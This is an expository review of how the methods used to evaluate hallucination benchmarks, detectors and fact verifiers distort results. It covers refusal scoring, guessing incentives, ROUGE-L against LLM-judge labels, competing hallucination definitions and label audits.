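| Model | Declined (%) | Wrong when attempted (%) | Correct, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 43 |
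| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 8 |

The last column, calculated from the others, would rank Llama 3.1 8B first among the 13 models tested, although it answered the fewest questions correctly. Such refusals would be right in another part of HalluLens, which asks about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and counts any information about them as a hallucination.

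*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) labels refusals as hallucinations. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a refusal as correct when the model lacks evidence. In its test of 100 questions without supporting text, every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. Refusals can also affect one measure in a study but not another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The models it tested declined between 1.27% and 31.51% of requests. Those refusals lower the share of replies that contain an invented package, but not the share of package names that are invented.

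### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks help hallucinations persist. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who choose models and training methods by their scores will end up with models that guess.

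"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations. The paper concludes that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

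Wei and colleagues had already suggested subtracting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about the penalty as part of the question. The instruction would be to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *q* of being right, the expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

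The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for declining, exactly when the probability *q* that the answer is correct is greater than the threshold *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 11.7 points per 100 questions and Opus 4 a score of 2.9. Opus 4 overtakes Gemini once the penalty exceeds about 1.3, but both scores are then negative, and a model that declined every question would score higher. Neither model was told of any penalty, and they might have declined different questions if they had been.

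Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*. Each of four models answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. The researchers didn't mention any scoring rule in the first comparison. The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores.

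| Model | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, with check (%) | Wrong, normal (%) | Wrong, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but anyone who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty above zero. Scores also rose at zero, but there the researchers replaced the check with a method that picked the better of the two answers and never declined, so that result is weaker evidence for the check.

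An instruction in the prompt can also change a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% on SimpleQA and o4-mini 20.6%, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini went from attempting 37% of the questions to attempting almost all of them, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its grades on the questions it had already attempted stayed the same, it correctly answered about 9% of those it had previously declined, so most of its refusals had been justified.

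### Objections to stated penalties

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated confidence threshold are closer to real use and could test whether a model can estimate how serious a mistake would be without being told. A model might follow a stated threshold well on a benchmark and still present guesses as facts in ordinary conversation.

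The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong answer about an elevator's capacity can do more harm than one about an acronym. The researchers reply that a stated threshold treats all models alike even if it is arbitrary, and that a benchmark can test several thresholds. But high penalties can favor a model that declines every question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than declining everything. OpenAI's web summary of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but a model that never answers also avoids them. *KGHaluBench* warns that too many refusals make a model less useful, and suggests that models should at least tell people where to find the information.

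Three grades also leave little room for degrees of doubt, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead trains models to state a confidence with each answer. It rewards correct answers and adds a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The reward for correct answers is still needed, because a model that always gave wrong answers with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score.

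Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of benchmark errors on scores. If the penalty is nine points and a grader rejects a correct answer, the model loses nine points instead of gaining one. OpenAI estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. A model that gave true answers to every question but was marked wrong on the faulty ones would score 70 points per 100 questions with this penalty, and 97 without it.

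## Labels used to test hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector can flag the answers from a model that are probably false. Researchers usually test detectors on question sets such as NQ-Open and TriviaQA, and use an automatic rule to label each answer as correct or hallucinated. In one study, replacing a word-overlap rule with an LLM judge lowered a detector's score from far above chance to slightly above chance. In another, a judge labelled 99% of one model's answers as hallucinations under one definition of hallucination and 59% under another. People labelled 51% as hallucinations.

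### From labels to a detector's score

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the reference answer. The score may be based, for example, on the model's uncertainty about the words it generated. Researchers then check whether the answers labelled as hallucinations got higher scores than the others. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower suspicion score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

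Suppose a detector gives higher scores to answers it rates as more likely to be hallucinated. It gives two correct answers scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.9. It ranks three of the four possible pairs of correct and wrong answers properly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Now suppose the correct answer that scored 0.6 is long, and the labelling rule marks it wrong. The three answers now labelled wrong all score above 0.2, so the AUROC rises to 1. The detector is no better than before, but its mistakenly high score for the long answer now matches the label.

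The most common rule in this field has been ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has *m* words, the answer has *P* words and the reference has *G*, then

ROUGE-L (F1) = 2*m* / (*P* + *G*)

Under ROUGE-L, an answer counts as correct if its score passes a threshold. For the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813". The reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words, one of which matches, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, any correct answer of six words or more fails. But if the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes. Other names for the same thing, such as "elevation" for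 "relief" on a topographic map, fail under ROUGE-L as they do under exact match.

The thresholds differ between papers. The table shows the rules that Valjakka and colleagues and Santilli and colleagues list for five detectors.

| Detector | An answer counts as correct if |
|---|---|
| SAR | ROUGE-L, or a measure of similar meaning, is above 0.5 |
| EigenScore | ROUGE-L is above 0.5 or, in a separate test, similarity of meaning is above 0.9 |
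| Local intrinsic dimension | ROUGE-L is at least 0.5 (0.3 in an extra test) |
| Semantic density | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 (0.1 to 1.0 in extra tests) |
| Semantic entropy | GPT-4 says it means the same as the reference, or word overlap passes 0.3 |

"23 episodes" would be wrong under the first two ROUGE-L rules and correct under the next two. Human labels are rare. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* lists 14 papers on hallucination detection methods. Two had people label the answers, five used a version of ROUGE, and another five used an LLM judge.

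### Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and the other from GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, without any source text. Their instructions were to be as brief as possible.

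The detectors measure uncertainty in different ways. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in an answer were, on average, according to the model's own probabilities. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy both compare ten answers to the same question, but semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. The other three use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. EigenScore compares these activations across several answers, while LogDet and effective rank measure how varied they are within one answer. The table shows the results for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no sample questions. The last row uses only the length of the answer.

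| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth to first among the six detectors. Perplexity falls the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's abstract reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the loss of 0.268 divided by the new score. Dividing by the original score, the method used in another of the paper's tables, gives about 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing scores. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

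The paper's conclusion describes "steep performance drops across all methods", which is true of Mistral but not of Llama. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy all improved for Llama under the judge's labels, some only slightly. Effective rank had the largest fall among Llama's averages, from 0.765 to 0.638.

Mistral's results changed more because ROUGE-L rejected so many of its answers. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of them as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%. At least 31% of Mistral's answers were therefore labelled as hallucinations by ROUGE-L but as correct by the judge. Adding five sample questions to the prompt raised accuracy to 20.9% under ROUGE-L but lowered it to 35.8% under the judge. As with InstructGPT, the samples mainly taught the model what form an answer should take. They also brought the two sets of detector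 scores closer together, although the perplexity detector's score still fell from 0.804 under ROUGE-L to 0.632 under the judge.

### How far people agreed with the judge

To decide which labels to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The three agreed well with one another (κ = 0.80). The published results fit a sample in which people called 70 answers hallucinated. The judge flagged 91 answers, 24 of them wrongly, and ROUGE-L flagged 167, 100 of them wrongly. Each missed three hallucinations. The judge's κ with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. (The main text says that ROUGE "fails to detect many hallucinations", but the figures show the opposite fault.)

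The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it shows which labeller is usually right when they conflict, but not how often either is wrong in general. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged in this sample were hallucinations, compared with 63% across all of Mistral's answers if the judge's labels are taken as correct. The judge also flagged 30% more answers than people did, so the AUROCs in the right-hand column of the table contain errors too.

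Both the people and the judge could mark an answer as a refusal, which the study then counted as a hallucination. This hardly affects Mistral's results on NQ-Open, where it declined 2% of the questions. But when Llama saw five sample questions, it declined 22% of the questions in SQuAD. Its hallucination rate there was 82% under the study's rule and would be about 59% if refusals didn't count as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), a more recent detector paper, also has its judge label refusals separately, but groups them with the correct answers. Flagging refusals would therefore raise a detector's score in the first study but lower it in *CHORD*.

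### Answer length as a shared error

Wrong labels do not always favour one detector over another. Suppose half of the answers are correct and a rule flips a share *p* of the labels at random. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives the effect:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

If 10% of the labels were flipped, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66. Both scores would be closer to 0.5, but the detectors would rank in the same order.

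Santilli and colleagues prove that the ranking of detectors can change when a detector and a labelling rule make the same kind of mistake. Answer length is one cause. A simple detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Each probability is below 1, so every extra word lowers the product. ROUGE-L also gives longer answers lower scores. When a correct answer is long, the detector wrongly flags it and ROUGE-L wrongly labels it incorrect, so the detector's mistake counts as a success.

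The detectors in Janiak and colleagues' study have this weakness to different degrees. For Mistral, the correlation with length was 0.89 for EigenScore and 0.80 for effective rank, which helps explain why both did well under ROUGE-L and why length alone did better than either. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information but raised the AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

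Perplexity's correlation with length was −0.42 for Mistral, so it tended to rate longer answers as less likely to be hallucinations. ROUGE-L marks most long answers wrong, so perplexity should have had an AUROC below 0.5 under its labels. But none of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, though many are close to it, which suggests that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever it did worse than guessing. If so, perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 may come from treating Mistral's most confident answers as hallucinations.

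Length can also help detect wrong answers, which still tended to be longer under the judge's labels. For Mistral without sample questions, length had an average AUROC of 0.644, higher than four of the six detectors. But when Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, length came last under LLM judges. Their prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use. Word count is therefore a useful baseline, but how hard it is to beat depends on the prompt.

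Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing the rule that favours it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* compared detectors under an average of several LLM judges, then under the most favourable rule for each detector. With this change, perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. The paper proposes calculating the AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. As a rule of thumb, using four judges instead of one halves the random variation in the result.

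### True details that the reference leaves out

Averaging over judges doesn't help if all of them apply the wrong definition. Valjakka and colleagues state their two criteria formally, as reference faithfulness (the reference supports everything in the answer) and factual correctness (nothing in the answer is false). Let *R* be the reference, let *R* ⊨ *c* mean that it gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, and let ¬*c* mean that *c* is false. Each definition labels an answer as a hallucination (1) under one condition, and otherwise labels it 0:

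*y*(faithfulness) = 1 if the answer contains a claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold

*y*(correctness) = 1 if the answer contains a claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or a specific, checkable claim that is false

The difference comes from claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, which include almost all claims when the reference is as short as "Bratislava". Valjakka and colleagues set out four typical cases, which the table illustrates with the invented painter Klara Weiss, who died in Bratislava in 1905. The last column adds a third definition, from Santilli and colleagues, who told their human raters to accept extra information unless it contradicted the reference, and not to use their own knowledge.

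| Answer to "Where did Klara Weiss die?" | Faithfulness | Correctness | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bratislava" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| "Bratislava, in 1905" | Hallucination | Accepted | Accepted |
| "Bratislava, in 1910" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Accepted |
| "Vienna" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The judge in Janiak and colleagues' study seems closest to the last column, because its prompt includes an example of a correct answer with extra detail but no example of a false detail. Its agreement with raters who follow the same rule therefore does not show that it would detect a false date.

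### Seven judges under two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the definition matters. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered all 300, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, checking the reference first and searching the web when it didn't settle a claim.

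Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. The correctness prompt counted information missing from the reference as a hallucination only if it was false, and included a series of questions for the judge to work through. The table shows the share of answers that each of several labellers marked as hallucinated, calculated from the published error counts.

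| Labeller | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 45 | 38 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 81 | 79 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness | 47 | 38 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, faithfulness | 67 | 57 | 89 |
| GPT-5 mini, correctness | 43 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 48 | 45 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 44 | 36 | 52 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 26 | 32 | 25 |

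Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted only three of Mistral's 300 answers, while the annotator accepted 147. A detector's AUROC on GPT-5.4's labels would depend entirely on how it scored those three answers relative to the other 297. Labels this lopsided could hardly support a ranking of detectors, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't test any detectors, so they don't show how much such labels would change a ranking.

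The faithfulness prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate by only two points for Mistral and nine for Gemma. The researchers don't know why two leading models responded so differently to the same instruction. Opus may have rejected only details it judged false, despite the instruction to ignore outside knowledge. Its results were closer to the human labels, but that doesn't show it was the better judge of faithfulness, because nobody labelled these answers by hand for faithfulness. Most of the answers went well beyond a short reference, so GPT-5.4's 99% could be close to the true rate under that definition.

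The two prompts also differed in length and layout, so the researchers ran a control with GPT-5 mini. They wrote a short version of the correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and compared all four prompts on the 900 answers.

| Definition in the prompt | Short prompt, κ with human | Structured prompt, κ with human |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

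Changing the definition therefore accounted for most of the difference. The key addition to the short prompt was one sentence saying that true information is not a hallucination even if it is absent from the reference. A third prompt, with extra rules for unusual cases, did not consistently improve results in the main test.

A correctness prompt requires a judge that can tell true details from false ones. Switching a weak judge to this prompt replaces one large error with another. When Llama 3 8B was the judge, the switch lowered the share of Mistral's answers it called hallucinated from 58% to 13%, and Llama missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations the annotator had found. All seven judges had passed a simple test of six made-up cases, so Llama could follow the rule when the answers were easy, but it probably lacked the knowledge to spot the false details in real answers.

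### Removing the extra detail

GPT-5 mini could have rejected true answers for reasons other than their extra detail. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with 140 answers that both the main annotator and a second annotator had accepted. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted everything except the words that answered the question, and was not allowed to add, change or reorder any words. People checked the shortened answers and discarded two. The deletions cut the average length of the remaining 138 from 48 words to 16.

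One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The original answer named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. GPT-5 mini labeled this a hallucination under the faithfulness prompt, but accepted the answer without the part about Victoria.

Deleting the extra detail cut the share of the 138 answers that GPT-5 mini rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%. The model changed its verdict from hallucinated to correct on 45 answers and the other way on four. Extra detail therefore caused more than half of the false rejections. It may also have caused some of the remaining false rejections, because the people who checked the shortened answers looked only at whether the main answer was still there, not whether all the extra detail was gone.

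The labels can also reject details that aren't facts about the subject. One question is whether the model owns a gun only for self-defence. In the original answer, the model said that it was an AI assistant and owned no physical objects, then discussed arguments about gun ownership until it reached its length limit. The reference states only that the speaker is an artificial intelligence and owns no objects, so it can't support the discussion of gun ownership. A detector tested on such labels could score well by recognising chatty answers.

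### A ranking that ROUGE-L reverses

According to the human annotator, Gemma hallucinated least and Mistral most. ROUGE-L reversed the order of the three models, with hallucination rates of 25% for Mistral, 26% for Llama and 32% for Gemma. Its rates for Mistral and Llama differ by only three answers, so its clearest error was giving Gemma the highest rate.

This happened even though the researchers tuned the ROUGE-L threshold for each model, trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that agreed best with the human labels. The best thresholds were 0.06 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in most detector papers. Mistral's answers were the longest, and long answers get low scores whether or not they are right. A threshold low enough to accept its correct answers also accepted 83 of its 153 hallucinations. When the researchers chose the thresholds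 on two-thirds of the answers and applied them to the rest, the order was the same, but the rates were 28%, 30% and 31%.

In Janiak and colleagues' study, ROUGE-L made the opposite error and rejected far too many answers. The difference comes from the threshold, since 0.3 rejects most long answers, true or false, while 0.03 accepts most of them. Even at the best thresholds, agreement with the human labels reached a κ of only 0.40 to 0.48.

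Entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, are sometimes suggested as a replacement. Valjakka and colleagues used one based on Google's T5 to check whether each answer followed from its reference. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it rejected 95% to 96% of each model's answers. This strictness matches the faithfulness definition, but it removes nearly all the differences between the models.

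### How reliable the human labels are

The comparison depends mostly on one annotator's labels. The second annotator labelled only 300 of the answers, and the study used those labels to measure agreement, not to correct the first annotator's. The researchers also didn't record how often the first annotator looked something up, which matters most for long answers because they contain many details. One accepted answer about ancient statues says that the Greeks and Romans used a technique called "flesh-toning", with a base coat of white or cream paint. An annotator who checked only the main point, that the statues were painted, would accept this detail whether or not it was true.

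The judges agreed less with the annotator as answers grew longer. The three best judges, all using the correctness prompt, disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and on 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of the 258 answers, out of 900, that reached the length limit and stopped mid-sentence, most of which were in TruthfulQA. The second annotator also agreed less with the first on these cut-off answers (κ = 0.75, against 0.83 on complete ones), but the drop was smaller than for the judges. The judges therefore probably made more mistakes on long answers, although some of the disagreement may come from details that the first annotator missed.

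The three models that wrote the answers are small and date from 2024, and all the questions are in English with short references. Current models make fewer factual errors, so true extra details probably account for a larger share of what a faithfulness judge rejects. Suppose a model adds true extra details to half of its answers. If it hallucinates in 50% of its answers, the faithfulness definition could at most double its measured hallucination rate, from 50% to 100%. If it hallucinates in only 5%, the definition could raise the measured rate elevenfold, from 5% to 55%.

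### When the source is supposed to limit the answer

Faithfulness is the right definition when a system must answer from a document. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built the TRIVIA+ benchmark for this purpose. Three models answered questions about supplied texts averaging 9,300 characters, and people labelled each sentence of the answers. They counted a sentence as unfaithful if the text contradicted it or didn't mention it. A text that long can support far more details than a one-word reference answer can, so a true detail is much less likely to be labelled unfaithful.

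The benchmark also offers a rough check on ROUGE. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept only questions on which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. The usual thresholds would label all of those answers hallucinations. Yet people found hallucinations in only 35% of the benchmark's 3,224 samples. That figure includes answers from the two other models, which the researchers didn't filter, and it measures whether the text supports an answer, not whether the answer matches the reference. Even so, low overlap was an unreliable sign that an answer was unfaithful.

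Some benchmarks avoid labelling by telling a model to write false answers, so the labels are known in advance. These deliberate errors are easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark of this kind, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural hallucinations.

Newer detector papers have mostly moved to LLM judges, and some test the judges first. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels for TruthfulQA and found that they agreed on 95.3% of answers. The judge missed fewer than 1% of the answers that people considered wrong, so nearly all its errors were correct answers that it marked as wrong. But the comparison excludes 147 of the 2,000 answers because the judge first called them hallucinated and then, on a second check, factual. These were presumably among the hardest to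 label, and the paper excludes such answers from the detector's test data too. The paper acknowledges that its AUROCs measure agreement with the automatic labels. That is a narrower claim than detecting hallucinations, and the same limit applies to every detector in this section scored without human labels.

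## Fact-checking test sets that were relabelled

A fact verifier is a model that decides whether a document supports a statement. FActScore's automatic version uses one to check each atomic fact against Wikipedia, and developers also use verifiers to train models to make fewer false statements. To choose between verifiers, researchers score them on test sets in which people have labelled each statement as supported or not.

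Wrong labels in these test sets can favour a worse verifier, which then misgrades other models. When researchers rechecked a set of 1,749 examples, they judged 16% of the labels wrong or open to dispute. Correcting or removing those examples raised the scores of nine verifiers by 8 to 13 points, but only one verifier changed its place relative to the others.

### From 1,749 examples to 344 disputes

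*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws its examples from 14 test sets. Eleven belong to LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements mostly from AI-written summaries and answers. The other three cover scientific claims (SciFact), claims that combine facts from several documents (Hover) and claims about tables and other complex material (CoverBench).

At about four minutes an example, checking every label would take one person 117 hours. The researchers reduced the work in three steps:

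1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict on each statement and explained it. In about 40% of the examples, at least one verdict contradicted the label.
2. GPT-4o mini judged the explanations on three criteria: whether they covered every part of the statement, whether the reasoning matched the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 examples passed all three.
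3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 examples with the model's explanation. They said whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

When neither annotator found anything debatable, the original label counted as wrong if both accepted the reasoning, and the model counted as wrong if both rejected it. Disagreements that might have been accidental were checked again, and all remaining cases counted as ambiguous.

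Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors. In one of the model errors, GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated patients instead of 14 and so rejected a correct figure. They corrected the 117 labels, moved the ambiguous examples into a separate test set called GrayFacts, and named the remaining 1,590 examples ClearFacts.

### "Red Devils" and other ambiguous statements

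One ambiguous example depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" mean the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, so the model labelled the statement as supported, but a labeller who didn't know the nickname might disagree. For short answers, a list of aliases would resolve the ambiguity. A verifier is supposed to rely on the document, so it is unclear how much outside knowledge it may use.

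Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four kinds, with 2.5% left over.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the statement names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement says it apologised |
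| Knowledge | 20.1% | "Red Devils" for Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198" |

The last example is hardly ambiguous, since most people would agree that 197.9 is around 198. But one annotator's doubt could be enough for an example to be classed as ambiguous, and in the first round the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. A more decisive pair might have found fewer ambiguous examples and more wrong labels or model errors.

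The annotators also saw the model's argument for its verdict, but no argument for the original label. Their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully. Both choices probably made the annotators more likely to agree with the models in close cases.

### One verifier's fall in the ranking

Seo and colleagues scored nine verifiers before and after the changes. Eight were general-purpose language models given instructions but no sample cases. The ninth, MiniCheck, is a small model trained to verify facts. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

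| Verifier | Original labels (%) | ClearFacts (%) | Change in rank | GrayFacts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 → 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7 → 7 | 10.6 |
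| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8 → 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 | 13.5 |

The paper says that label problems "can significantly affect the model rankings", but only three of the 36 pairs formed by the nine verifiers changed order. All three included MiniCheck, so the other eight verifiers kept their relative order. Kendall's tau is therefore (33 − 3)/36, or 0.83, compared with 0.23 when human grading replaced exact match in Kamalloo and colleagues' study.

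MiniCheck's exact rank is also uncertain, because it is only half a point (about eight examples) behind R1-Llama and level with Qwen 2.5 to one decimal place. The comparison with o1 is clearer. MiniCheck, a small, cheap verifier, led that much larger model by 0.7 points under the original labels but trails it by 4.2 under the new ones.

Researchers still use ClearFacts. *SEVA* (2026) reports a 4.1-point gain on it from a training method, about half the smallest gain from relabelling. In *TriQua* (2026), two Qwen 3.5 models scored 86.2% and 87.6% with sample cases in the prompt, compared with 88.7% for o1 with sample cases in 2025. Remaining label errors could be one reason the newer models did no better, though the two Qwen models are not the strongest of 2026.

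### Errors that models and labellers share

An audit that rechecks labels only where they differ from a model's answers can't find mistakes that the model and the original labeller both made. It therefore favours the models whose answers were used to choose which labels to recheck.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and verifier A is right about 90% of the statements, whether or not their labels are. It agrees with 820 labels, because both are right on 810 statements and both are wrong on 10. People then review the other 180 labels without making any mistakes, and correct 90 of them. A now scores 91%, because the 10 shared errors still count as correct answers. In general,

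score after the audit = true accuracy + share of statements that the verifier and the labellers both got wrong

Verifier B is also right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's and it was not used in the audit. It scores 89.2% on the corrected labels, so A leads by 1.8 points although the two are equally accurate. The bias grows if A tends to get the same statements wrong as the labellers. If A shares 50 of their 100 mistakes and its true accuracy is still 90%, it will score 95% after the audit.

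Seo and colleagues left 1,405 labels unread. A model had disputed about 350 of these, but GPT-4o mini rejected its explanations, even though a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unread labels may be wrong, and say preliminary experiments suggested that such cases were rare, but they give no figure.

The ranking leaves out the four screening models to limit the bias. This doesn't remove it, because o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and all eight general-purpose models used the same prompt as the screening models. These models probably disputed many of the same labels as the screening models. A dispute from MiniCheck never triggered a review, so some of MiniCheck's fall may come from the design of the audit.

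A random check of undisputed labels would show how many errors an audit missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did a small check of this kind in *RT4CHART*, when they relabelled RAGTruth, a test set of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. A language model disputed 1,546 of the 2,675 labels, and two of the researchers reviewed those. They also inspected 70 of the 1,129 undisputed labels and found more than 98% correct, which means at most one error. But even with one error in 70, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%, or close to 90 of the undisputed labels.

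*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured label quality by asking PhD-level specialists to check statements from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with statements whose answers were known hidden among them. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden statements correctly. After four rounds of reviewing disputes raised by AI agents, they judged 90.9% correctly. Auditing disputes can therefore remove most errors when the models raising them are good enough. However, about four-fifths of the hidden statements contained errors that the researchers had inserted, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

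### Why strong models did badly on the ambiguous examples

On GrayFacts, scored against the original labels, o1 got 9.4%, which means it contradicted nearly every label. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5%. Seo and colleagues suggest that these results arose because the source test sets treat ambiguous cases differently. But if the labels were merely inconsistent, a model should score about the same as a coin toss, roughly 40%.

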